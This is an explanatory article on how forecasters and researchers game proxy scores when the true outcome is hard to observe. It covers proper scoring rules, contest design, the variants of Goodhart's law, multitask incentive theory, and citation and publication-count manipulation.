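# Gaming of proxy scores for forecasts and research when the truth is hard to observe

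## Scoring with and without an observable outcome

Forecasters and researchers often receive money, rank or reputation according to a score. The scorer wants to reward a target, such as the accuracy of a forecast or the quality of a paper. When nobody can observe the target in time, or at all, the scorer uses a proxy, an observable stand-in such as a citation count, a reviewer's rating, a market price or the answers other people gave. Gaming means raising one's proxy score without improving the target. A forecaster can do this by predicting what the judge will believe, regardless of the truth, and a scientist can do it by splitting one study into four thin papers. The subject draws on epistemology, the study of knowledge and well-founded belief, and on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested people to do what the rule-writer wants.

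### When everyone can see the outcome

Forecasts are easiest to score when the outcome will soon be public. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome, so a forecast on a yes-or-no question needs only one number p, the probability of yes. Once the outcome is known, the scorer sets y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The Brier score is (p − y)², and the logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With these definitions, lower is better for both scores. Platforms vary the details. For example, Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a Brier score that adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible.

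As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was looking in 1950 for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Statisticians now call such a rule proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If every other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 and reports r. Their expected score is

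0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = r² − 1.4r + 0.7
= (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports r, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when r = q, and the second is uncertainty that no report can remove. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

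Many sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the score is the probability placed on the right answer, and higher is better. The same forecaster's expected score is now 0.3 + 0.4r, which is largest at r = 1, so they do best by claiming to be certain. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes false certainty. Based on the figures in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not.

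Propriety concerns only which number a forecaster reports, not whether they answer the question or how hard they think first. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a related complaint about an earlier Metaculus points system. The system was proper, but on many questions a forecaster gained points even with a maximally wrong answer, so anyone collecting points had reason to answer everything.

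### Prizes for rank and the choice of questions

The proof also assumes that the forecaster wants a good score. Most contests reward a good rank instead, which changes the best report. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one prize. One believes an event has probability 0.8 and the other 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which they believe has probability 0.2. If the first forecaster instead reports anything above 0.9 while the other stays honest, they win whenever the event happens, which they believe has probability 0.8. Reporting 0.95 would worsen their expected Brier score by only 0.0225 but quadruple their chance of the prize.

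Witkowski and colleagues give the real example of Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on US college basketball run by Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. He built one model of the games and another of what rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others over five questions. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one answer, and 17.3% when distorting two. With around ten questions, the gain from distorting a single answer had mostly disappeared.

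A long contest does not always restore honesty, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Organisers commonly believe that a long enough contest will, and the previous result fits that belief. In the counterexample, one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, while the rivals know nothing and report 0.5. The expert is far ahead on expected score and can lose only through bad luck, so they improve their chance of winning by moving halfway towards their rivals, for instance reporting 0.7 when they know the probability is 0.9. This lowers their average score but also its variance. The incentive remains however many events the contest has. The set-up is extreme, and Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay close to honest when each is unsure enough about the other's ability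 and about the outcomes.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best for every possible belief. Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *WOMAC* that they knew of no meaningful competition that had adopted it, and attributed this partly to organisers' dislike of chance. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed score relative to the other participants. It calls this method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. Metaculus still awards medals by rank, with gold for the top 1%, according to its *Medals FAQ*.

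Forecasters can also game a proper score by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16. A question with a true probability of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21 even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly, so answering it worsens the average in expectation. Sempere and Lawsen proved more generally that, to protect an average of p(1 − p), a forecaster should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. For an average of 0.16, that means skipping everything between 20% and 80%, where decision-makers arguably most need help.

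Good Judgment Open avoids this by adding up the differences between a forecaster's scores and the crowd's, counting a skipped question as zero. But this gives people a reason to copy the crowd. Because squared error is convex, the crowd's average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, so a forecaster who knows nothing about a question gains by repeating that forecast. For this reason, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many questions.

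Averaging scores over time can also make a proper scoring rule improper. In an example from Sempere and Lawsen, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after the question opens, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. If the platform averages daily scores up to the day the question resolves, the first two weeks make up the whole score when the event happens but only 2/52 of it when it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 10% then maximizes their expected score by reporting 74% during those two weeks. Metaculus fixes the weight of each day in advance and scores the days after an early resolution as zero. Under rules dated June 2024, Good Judgment Open still averages scores over the days on which a forecast was active, then multiplies the average by the share of possible days covered.

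### Why the target can be out of reach

The organiser can in principle fix all these faults by rewriting the scoring rule, because the outcome eventually becomes known. But many of the questions that matter most to governments and funders have no observable outcome on which to base a rule.

The outcome of a forecast may be decades away. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and skilled forecasters about threats to humanity, including the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Three years later, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, all of them short-range, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so trusting the forecasters who did best on the short-range questions would not favour either high or low estimates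 of long-run risk. Those questions may also have been a weak test of judgement, since individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change.

Paying for accurate forecasts of a catastrophe raises a further problem, because the catastrophe may prevent the payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of the field, describes a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The employee gets paid only if the firm survives, so the most profitable answer is zero, whatever the real probability.

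Other questions are counterfactual: they concern what would happen under a choice that may never be made. One example is how many Americans COVID-19 would have killed with a national mask mandate, compared with none. Only one of the two outcomes can be observed. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) points out that forecasting deaths under each condition and subtracting does not isolate the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives might therefore correctly predict more deaths if a mandate is imposed than if it isn't.

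Some outcomes could be observed but cost too much to check. A laboratory could rerun a published experiment to see whether it replicates, but few funders would pay for this for every paper whose reliability somebody wants to know. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) groups such cases with policy effects and distant events, as questions whose answer is "inaccessible or prohibitively expensive" to obtain.

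Research quality is even harder to score than a distant or counterfactual forecast. Such a forecast at least concerns a definite question, though the scorer cannot answer it. Research quality has no agreed measure, so part of the difficulty is defining the question. Lehmann's opening example is a journal editor who relies on reviewers to judge a paper. Even if the editor could see everything, including every replication and every later use of the result, two competent readers might still disagree about how much weight to give originality relative to rigour, and no further observation would settle the disagreement.

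### Four kinds of stand-in

Scorers who cannot reach the target have four broad substitutes.

| Stand-in | Example | One way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Observable indicator | Citations to a paper, upvotes on a comment | Produce many slight items that each collect a little credit |
| Later judgement | An evaluator's verdict some years on | Forecast the evaluator's known leanings |
| Crowd or market price | The price of a bet on a set date | Publish false news that moves the price |
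| Peers' reports | The answers of other forecasters to the same question | Agree on an answer that takes no work |

The designers of Metaculus wanted to reward useful comments. Counting total upvotes would have encouraged people to write many poor comments, and using the average would have discouraged them from commenting at all. They chose an h-index, a measure borrowed from citation counting, which is the largest number h such that a person has h comments with at least h upvotes each. This is a compromise between two ways of gaming the score, but upvotes remain a proxy for usefulness under any formula. Goodhart's law describes the wider tendency of a measure to lose its value once rewards depend on it.

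False news has moved a market price at least once. In 2017, a group called Delphi Analytica released a poll, widely thought to be fake, that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70, according to a news report that Sempere and Lawsen quote. The main motive may have been to make trouble for the press. But if a third party had been scoring forecasters against that day's price, anyone who knew the poll was coming could have used it to score well.

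Forecasters can be scored on whether they agree with each other, without observing any outcome. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. If all three answer zero, none can gain by changing their answer alone, so an answer given without research is as stable as a carefully researched one. Peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how their reports relate statistically to other people's, began as an attempt to improve on simple agreement.

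### Gaming and honest error

A proxy can mismeasure its target even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In an example from *WOMAC*, an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens. A good forecaster who said 0.06 gets a Brier score of 0.88, while an uninformed one who said 0.5 gets 0.25, which is better. This happens without any gaming, because a single outcome is a noisy measure of the underlying probability. Official figures can also be wrong. Good Judgment Open mentions a publication by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that overstated figures for Pakistan by a factor of one thousand. The organisation corrected them after the platform got in touch.

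Luck of this sort averages out over many independent questions, but gaming does not, because it pushes the score in the contestant's favor each time. A persistent gap between score and target can also come from honest error, as when a panel of reviewers who share a mistaken belief make the same mistake on every paper. The gap is due to gaming when it comes from how people respond to the scoring rule.

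It can be hard to tell from a leaderboard whether the top users were lucky or strategic. When the designers of Metaculus tried ranking users by average score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. When they required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered between 30 and 40. The designers attributed the first result to luck, and averages over small samples do vary widely. But strategic users who stop answering once their average looks good would produce the same pattern. The designers' remedy counters both by giving anyone who has answered fewer than 40 questions a score of zero for each question they are short.

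Forecasters can game a score without planning to. Sempere and Lawsen looked at a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand by April 2021. They thought the crowd's probability was too high at the start, which is the pattern the flawed time-averaging would reward, but they did not think forecasters had done this deliberately. People treat scores as feedback and drift towards whatever earned them points before. One question is weak evidence, though, and the crowd may simply have misjudged Thai politics.

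Noise in the scores is also part of why distorting a forecast can help a contestant in a contest for rank. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting could be an equilibrium, even with a single prize and no lottery, if organisers could score forecasts against the true probability instead of the one outcome that occurred. In an equilibrium, no contestant gains by deviating alone. This is a weaker requirement than Witkowski and colleagues' condition that honesty be strictly best whatever the others do, so the two results are compatible. Because nobody knows the true probability, *WOMAC* substitutes an estimate built from the other contestants' forecasts. It offers theoretical motivation and tests on past data for that version, but no direct proof that contestants benefit from honesty.

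## Why a proxy fails once people are rewarded for it

### What Goodhart and Campbell wrote

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Economists can measure money in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these measures no longer tracked income reliably. The oil shock and a property bust explained some of this, but the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. In *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted in 2018, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited evidence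 for it.

The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

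The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a later paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is stronger than either original because "ceases" allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree. It also leaves out Campbell's second law, about damage to the activity itself. Strathern's own example was milder: the more universities expect students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another.

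### Luck at the top of the ranking

None of these statements explains why the relationship breaks. The researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed at least four separate mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sets them out more formally and calls them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires someone other than the scorer to have their own aims.

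The regressional mechanism is the simplest. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors that happened to raise the score. Let U be the quality of a piece of work and X the error in its score, so that the score is M = U + X. Suppose that U and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. To find the expected quality of work that scores m, choose a number w for which U − wM has no covariance with M:

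Cov(U − wM, M) = var(U) − w[var(U) + var(X)] = 0
w = var(U) / (var(U) + var(X)).

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. Knowing the score therefore reveals nothing about U − wM, which has an average of zero, and so

E[U | M = m] = m × var(U) / (var(U) + var(X)).

If quality and error have equal variances, work that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. The other 1.5 is luck.

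Whoever leads a short forecasting tournament has probably been lucky as well as skilled. If skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, the leader should expect to fall halfway back to the average next time. Similarly, the grant application with the highest rating tends to be overrated. Averaging several reviewers' ratings reduces this error. With four reviewers whose errors are independent, the error variance falls to a quarter. If a single reviewer's error variance equals the variance in true quality, an average rating 3 points above the mean then implies an expected quality 2.4 points above it.

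Nobody has gamed anything here, and the item with the highest score is still the best choice, because expected quality rises with the score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* therefore objects that this isn't Goodhart's law, because the measure was imperfect before anyone used it and has become no worse. That seems right by Goodhart's own wording, since no regularity has collapsed. Manheim replied that the paper connects this case to a less obvious fact, that the item with the highest score is often not the best one, even when score and quality are closely related.

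People can exploit this effect. Campbell mentions rumours that some remedial education programmes taught only the pupils who had scored lowest on an initial test. If the tests have equal variances, pupils who score 3 below average on one will score 1.5 below average on the next, even without any teaching. The people running a programme whose funding depends on improvement could take credit for that gain.

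### Scores outside their usual range

In the extremal mechanism, a proxy works over an ordinary range of values but fails beyond it, and selecting hard on the proxy takes the scorer into the range where it fails. Manheim and Garrabrant say the proxy can fail because the scorer fitted a simple rule to a relationship that was always more complicated, or because the relationship changes past some point. One of their examples is an instrument that under-reads wind speeds above its design limit.

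Suppose a forecasting platform finds that people who update their forecasts often are more accurate, and recruits the hundred users who update most. Ordinary users may update often because they follow the news closely, but the top hundred may include many automated accounts that nudge each forecast every hour. Or suppose a research funder knows that experiments with larger samples give more reliable results, and so backs the proposals with the largest samples. Many of these may rely on records collected for another purpose, with no random assignment. The main error in such data is bias, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

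Selecting more strongly for a high score can even lower quality. Suppose score and quality tend to rise together in most work, but limited time rules out any combination in which score² + quality² exceeds 25. Work that scores 3 can then have a quality of up to 4, but work with the highest possible score, 5, must have a quality of 0. A judge who picks the top-scoring entry from a few dozen will probably get a good one, but with an unlimited supply, the top-scoring entry would have a quality close to zero.

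### Rules that act on the proxy

In the causal mechanism, the scorer intervenes to raise the proxy, but the target does not improve. Suppose accurate forecasters tend to write long explanations, so a platform requires 300 words with every forecast. If carefulness caused both the length and the accuracy, the requirement makes explanations longer but forecasts no more accurate. This can happen even when every forecaster complies in good faith.

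In research, a journal might notice that papers with public data replicate more often, and require all authors to publish their data. If the pattern exists only because careful laboratories chose to share, the rule will get data from careless laboratories without making them more careful. Sharing might still improve research, because it lets other people find mistakes. The journal can't tell from past papers whether sharing itself helps, because the authors chose whether to share. It would learn more by imposing the rule on a random half of its papers.

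Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failures can occur even when the scorer understands every relationship correctly, because the scorer's own action changes those relationships. For instance, a planner's accurate model of the wind in a valley may become inaccurate once the planner fills the valley with windmills.

### People who respond to the rule

In the adversarial mechanism, people know the scoring rule and have different aims from the scorer. Sometimes they already had those aims, and sometimes the reward creates them. An example of the latter is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Most gaming by forecasters and scientists, such as splitting one study into several thin papers, is also closer to the case where the reward creates the aims.

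People can game a score by making the other mechanisms worse. Suppose a forecaster of exactly average ability, with a quality of zero, secretly opens ten accounts whose scores differ only by luck. Each account's error has a variance of 1. The forecaster shows an employer only the best account, which has an expected score of about 1.54. An employer who applies the regression formula with equal variances will infer a quality of 0.77. The formula fails because it assumes that errors average zero, and the forecaster has picked out a positive one. A scientist does much the same by trying ten analyses and reporting the most striking. The scientist usually gains less, because ten analyses of one data set tend to share their errors.

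The adversarial category is wide. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests splitting it, for instance by separating people who report false information from people who respond to a badly designed reward. Manheim agreed that the category was less clear than the others. Manheim later argued that every failure involving several people is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, the adversarial category describes who causes the failure, and the other three describe how it happens.

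Most of Campbell's evidence is about adversarial behaviour. Some American police forces were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. According to research Campbell cites, officers failed to record complaints, or waited to record them until they had solved the case. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some committed by other people. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied, correctly, that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test.

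Campbell calls this evidence "predominantly anecdotal". A comparison of Chicago's vote count with its census is more informative. People distrusted the vote count despite its elaborate safeguards, yet trusted the census, which had few. Campbell attributes this to votes having long decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. The comparison covers only one city and relies on public trust as a guide to accuracy. Still, it suggests that the size of the reward can matter more than how easy a number is to falsify.

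Gaming can grow quickly as the reward for it rises. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who can alter, at a cost, the information that a prediction formula uses to judge them. Suppose the formula gives an item a weight of β, and raising that item by x costs a person kx²/2. The person gains βx from the higher prediction, so their best choice is x = β/k, which inflates the prediction by β²/k. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the inflation. With several items, Hennessy and Goodhart found that the bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. These results assume that the cost rises with the square of the manipulation.

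Scorers do not always want to catch gaming. Goodhart observed that authorities that set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation.

### Effort on quality and effort on the score

The regression formula treats quality as fixed, but a reward can change how people spend their time and therefore the quality of their work. Suppose every researcher has some spare hours. Using them for better experiments would raise both quality and score by 1, while using them for presentation would raise only the score, by 2. Researchers who care only about their score will choose presentation. If they all do, the ranking is the same as if they had all chosen experiments, but everyone's quality is 1 lower. Checking only whether better researchers still rank higher would not reveal this loss.

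The ranking becomes less accurate if some people game more than others. Suppose quality and ordinary error each have a variance of 1, and gaming adds an amount that is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 2 across people. The weight in the regression formula then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so a score 3 above average implies an expected quality 0.75 above average instead of 1.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should set pay when workers divide their effort in this way. One of their examples is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. The model assumes that

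- an hour of work costs the builder the same whichever task it goes to,
- the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and
- the job is worthless to the owner without some effort on the unmeasured task.

Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the builder to put every hour into speed, because an hour spent on speed takes no more effort than an hour spent on anything else in the job and also earns money. The job is worth nothing when all the hours go into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder doesn't care how the hours are divided and will follow the owner's wishes. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

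Many jobs are less extreme. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived the best bonus when only task 1 is measurable and the worker would put some effort into both tasks. If the worker does not mind risk, it is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. C₁₂ describes how much harder work on one task makes extra work on the other, and C₂₂ describes how quickly extra unmeasured work gets harder. So the bonus should equal the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more, the employer should pay no bonus, even if the measure is perfectly accurate. But if work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer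 should pay a larger bonus. This may be true of a laboratory where careful records also make papers quicker to write.

The case for a fixed wage depends on people working without a bonus. That's plausible for a scientist who likes the work or a hobbyist forecaster, but less so for someone answering hundreds of dull questions for money. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a study of electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. This fits their theory that poor measurement favours employment with weak incentives, but it doesn't directly test whether weak incentives produce better work. They also note that commercial building contracts often penalise delay while home remodelling contracts rarely do, which they attribute to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and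 check quality.

### Mild and severe failure

How badly a proxy fails depends on how large its errors can be and on whose scores they raise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy too far does not help the target, from a strong form, in which it harms the target. They assumed that errors were independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and added a benign form. They represented pressure on a proxy by keeping only items that score above a cut-off, m, and looking at what happens to the remaining items as m rises.

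A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, and light-tailed if they are about as common.

| Form | As the cut-off rises | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The score stays informative and the target approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed target, light-tailed independent errors |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the target still approaches its maximum | Target and errors both normal, with the target varying more than the errors |
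| Weak | The expected target stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed target, heavy-tailed independent errors |
| Strong | The expected target falls to its minimum | Light-tailed target, heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the target is low |

When target and errors are both heavy-tailed and independent, the result depends on which has the heavier tail.

People can easily mistake the benign form for something worse. With independent errors and equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across the whole pool but only about 0.31 among the 1.7% of items that score above 3, because their scores are bunched just above the cut-off and most of the differences between them are noise. Yet the average quality of those items is about 1.75, compared with zero for the pool. A funder who studied only successful applicants might find that ratings barely predicted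 who did well, and wrongly conclude that they had been useless for choosing those applicants.

If quality and error have a covariance of c, Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for the normal case is that the average quality above a high cut-off m is roughly

m × (var(U) + c) / (var(U) + var(X) + 2c).

When c = 0, this is the earlier regression formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for cases where quality varies more than error. That condition is sufficient because it guarantees that var(U) + c is positive, and the sign of var(U) + c determines whether quality rises or falls. The sum can be negative if errors vary more than quality and mostly favour weak work. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, people who score above 4 are about 1.1 below average in quality. Gaming could produce this pattern if the weakest researchers do most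 of it, which is plausible because they have the least to gain from an honest measurement.

Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. If they are independent of quality and quality is light-tailed, nearly every extreme score comes from an enormous error, so the average quality of the top scorers drifts back towards that of the whole pool. A ranking of traders by total profit may have this problem, since one huge lucky bet can earn more than years of skilled trading.

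In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, low quality tends to come with large errors. Average quality above a cut-off m then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means that errors have a lighter tail. With k = 3 and a smallest possible error of 1, a cut-off of 10 leaves an average quality of about 0.01, compared with 1 in the whole pool. Lighter tails therefore make average quality fall faster. This results from how this example links error to quality, and it doesn't mean that light-tailed errors are generally worse.

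These results describe what happens in the limit of increasingly strict selection, while a real funder might select the top tenth of applicants. Majka and El-Mhamdi also don't consider people who manipulate the score on purpose. Such people can change the size of the score's errors and choose whose scores to raise, so a proxy that was benign when the scorer tested it may not stay benign.

### Whether a flawed measure beats none

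The popular version of Goodhart's law is false if taken literally, because some proxies keep selecting good work under any amount of pressure, provided their errors are well behaved. Campbell gave the American cost-of-living index as a practical counterexample. It seemed relatively immune to distortion even though it was already a recognised tool for making decisions, and Campbell wanted researchers to study why.

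A proxy that gets worse may still be better than having no proxy. In the earlier example, researchers can spend spare hours either on experiments, which add 1 to quality, or on presentation. Suppose they would all choose experiments if there were no score. A funder who picks one of them at random then gets an expected quality of 1. Once there is a score, everyone switches to presentation and loses that 1, but the funder can now choose someone who scores 3 above the average, with an expected quality of 1.5. The funder gains 0.5, but anyone who relies on the whole field's work is worse off, because average quality has fallen from 1 to 0.

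If people also differ in how much they game, with the same variance of 2 as before, a researcher at the same point in the ranking scores about 4.2 above the average but has an expected quality of only 1.06. That is hardly better than a random choice from people who were not being scored. The numbers are invented, but they show why a funder who needs a few good applicants might defend a proxy that is bad for the field.

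Consulting a proxy is safer than paying people by it. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for a fixed wage instead of a bonus, but an employer who pays a fixed wage can still look at performance figures. The distinction is hard to maintain in research, because a grant or a job is itself a reward, and applicants will work out which figures the committee looks at.

Scorers who give up a measure also have to decide some other way. Campbell thought the impressions of staff, clients and observers should count for more than they usually did, and that a figure that contradicted them was suspect until someone could explain the discrepancy. But he had no great faith in unaided judgement either. He complained that administrators with more applicants than places on a programme often refused to hold a lottery because it felt like "playing God", yet were willing to rely on their own "incompetent and partisan"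 judgement.

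## How citations, publication counts and review scores are gamed

Universities and funders often judge researchers by a few numbers. They use publication counts to estimate how much useful work someone has done. They use citation counts, the number of later works that refer to a paper, to estimate how much other researchers have relied on it. A review score is one expert's numerical rating of a paper or proposal. All three would be imperfect measures even if nobody tried to influence them.

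### How well the figures track quality to begin with

People can cite a paper without checking it. Replications are one way to test whether highly cited work is reliable. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used the results of three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate had about 153 more citations on average than papers that replicated. Only 12% of citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results.

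The projects covered few papers, and a handful of famous ones can dominate an average of citations. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers over the past two decades*, Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) reached a milder conclusion about more than 14,000 papers. They used a model trained on the text of papers with known replication results to estimate how likely the others were to replicate. A paper's citations were unrelated to its estimate, but authors with more publications and citations over their careers tended to write papers with higher estimates. Citation counts may therefore be more useful for judging a career than a single paper. Replicability is also only part of quality, since a trivial result can replicate perfectly. Even large efforts such as the SCORE programme in the social sciences can repeat only a small share of published research.

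Two conference experiments tested how far a paper's fate depends on who happens to review it. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Committees that accepted 22.5% of papers by drawing lots would have disagreed about

2 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 35%.

The real committees therefore did better than chance, but each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that a different committee would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

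In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers from their 2014 experiment. They attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Scores had no correlation with citations seven years later among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected papers. They concluded that the conference had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepting papers by score would produce some of this pattern by itself, because most differences in score among papers above a high cut-off are noise.

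### Thin papers

The simplest way to raise a publication count is to divide a study among several papers. Suppose a study has four results and forty later papers each use one of them, ten per result. If the author publishes each result separately instead of all four together, the total stays at forty citations, but the publication count rises from one to four. If the author has no other work, their h-index also rises from 1 to 4. Some evaluators therefore limit how many works a person can submit.

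Public databases make thin papers quick to produce. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked at papers that used NHANES, a large American health survey, to link one possible cause to one disease. They found about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many of the links were probably due to chance. When Suchak and colleagues corrected the papers on depression for the number of links researchers had tested, about half of the links were no longer statistically significant.

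Publishing the same data more than once can also mislead people who combine studies. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues examined trials of the anti-nausea drug ondansetron in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (1997). About 17% of the published reports repeated data from other reports without acknowledgement, and counting the repeats made the drug look 23% more effective than it was.

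Paying by the paper may not always lower quality. Australia began to distribute some university funding by publication counts in the 1990s. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) found that the country's share of indexed papers had risen by 25% in a decade while its citation impact had fallen relative to other countries. For years this was the standard example of a count that rewarded quantity at the expense of quality. But *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström, 2017) argued that the fall came too early for the formula to have caused it, and that impact improved afterwards. Butler's own figures support the point about timing, since they show Australia dropping from sixth to tenth in citation impact among eleven countries between 1988 and 1993.

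### Self-citation and the Italian promotion rule

Researchers have good reason to cite themselves, since most build on their own earlier work. Van Noorden and Singh Chawla (2019) reported in *Hundreds of extreme self-citing scientists revealed in new database* that, among about 100,000 highly cited researchers, the median researcher got 12.7% of their citations from themselves or their co-authors. At least 250 got more than half their citations that way.

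A few well-placed self-citations can raise an h-index more than many poorly placed ones. A researcher with ten papers cited nine times each has an h-index of 9, and can raise it to 10 by citing all ten in one new paper.

A law passed in Italy at the end of 2010 requires anyone who wants to become a professor to qualify first in a national assessment. In the sciences, candidates originally had to beat the median professor in their field on at least two of three measures: number of papers, citations and h-index. The assessment counted self-citations.

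Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, compared Italy with the other rich countries in the G10 from 2000 to 2016. They measured "inwardness", the share of a country's citations that come from papers by its own researchers, which captures both self-citation and favours between compatriots. Italy's inwardness followed a similar trend to that of other countries until about 2009. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by about eight percentage points, roughly four more than the average rise elsewhere, and became the highest among the G10's European members. International collaboration can also raise inwardness, because a paper with authors in two countries counts as domestic in both. But Italian researchers collaborated abroad less than those in the G10's other European countries, so collaboration is unlikely to explain Italy's rise.

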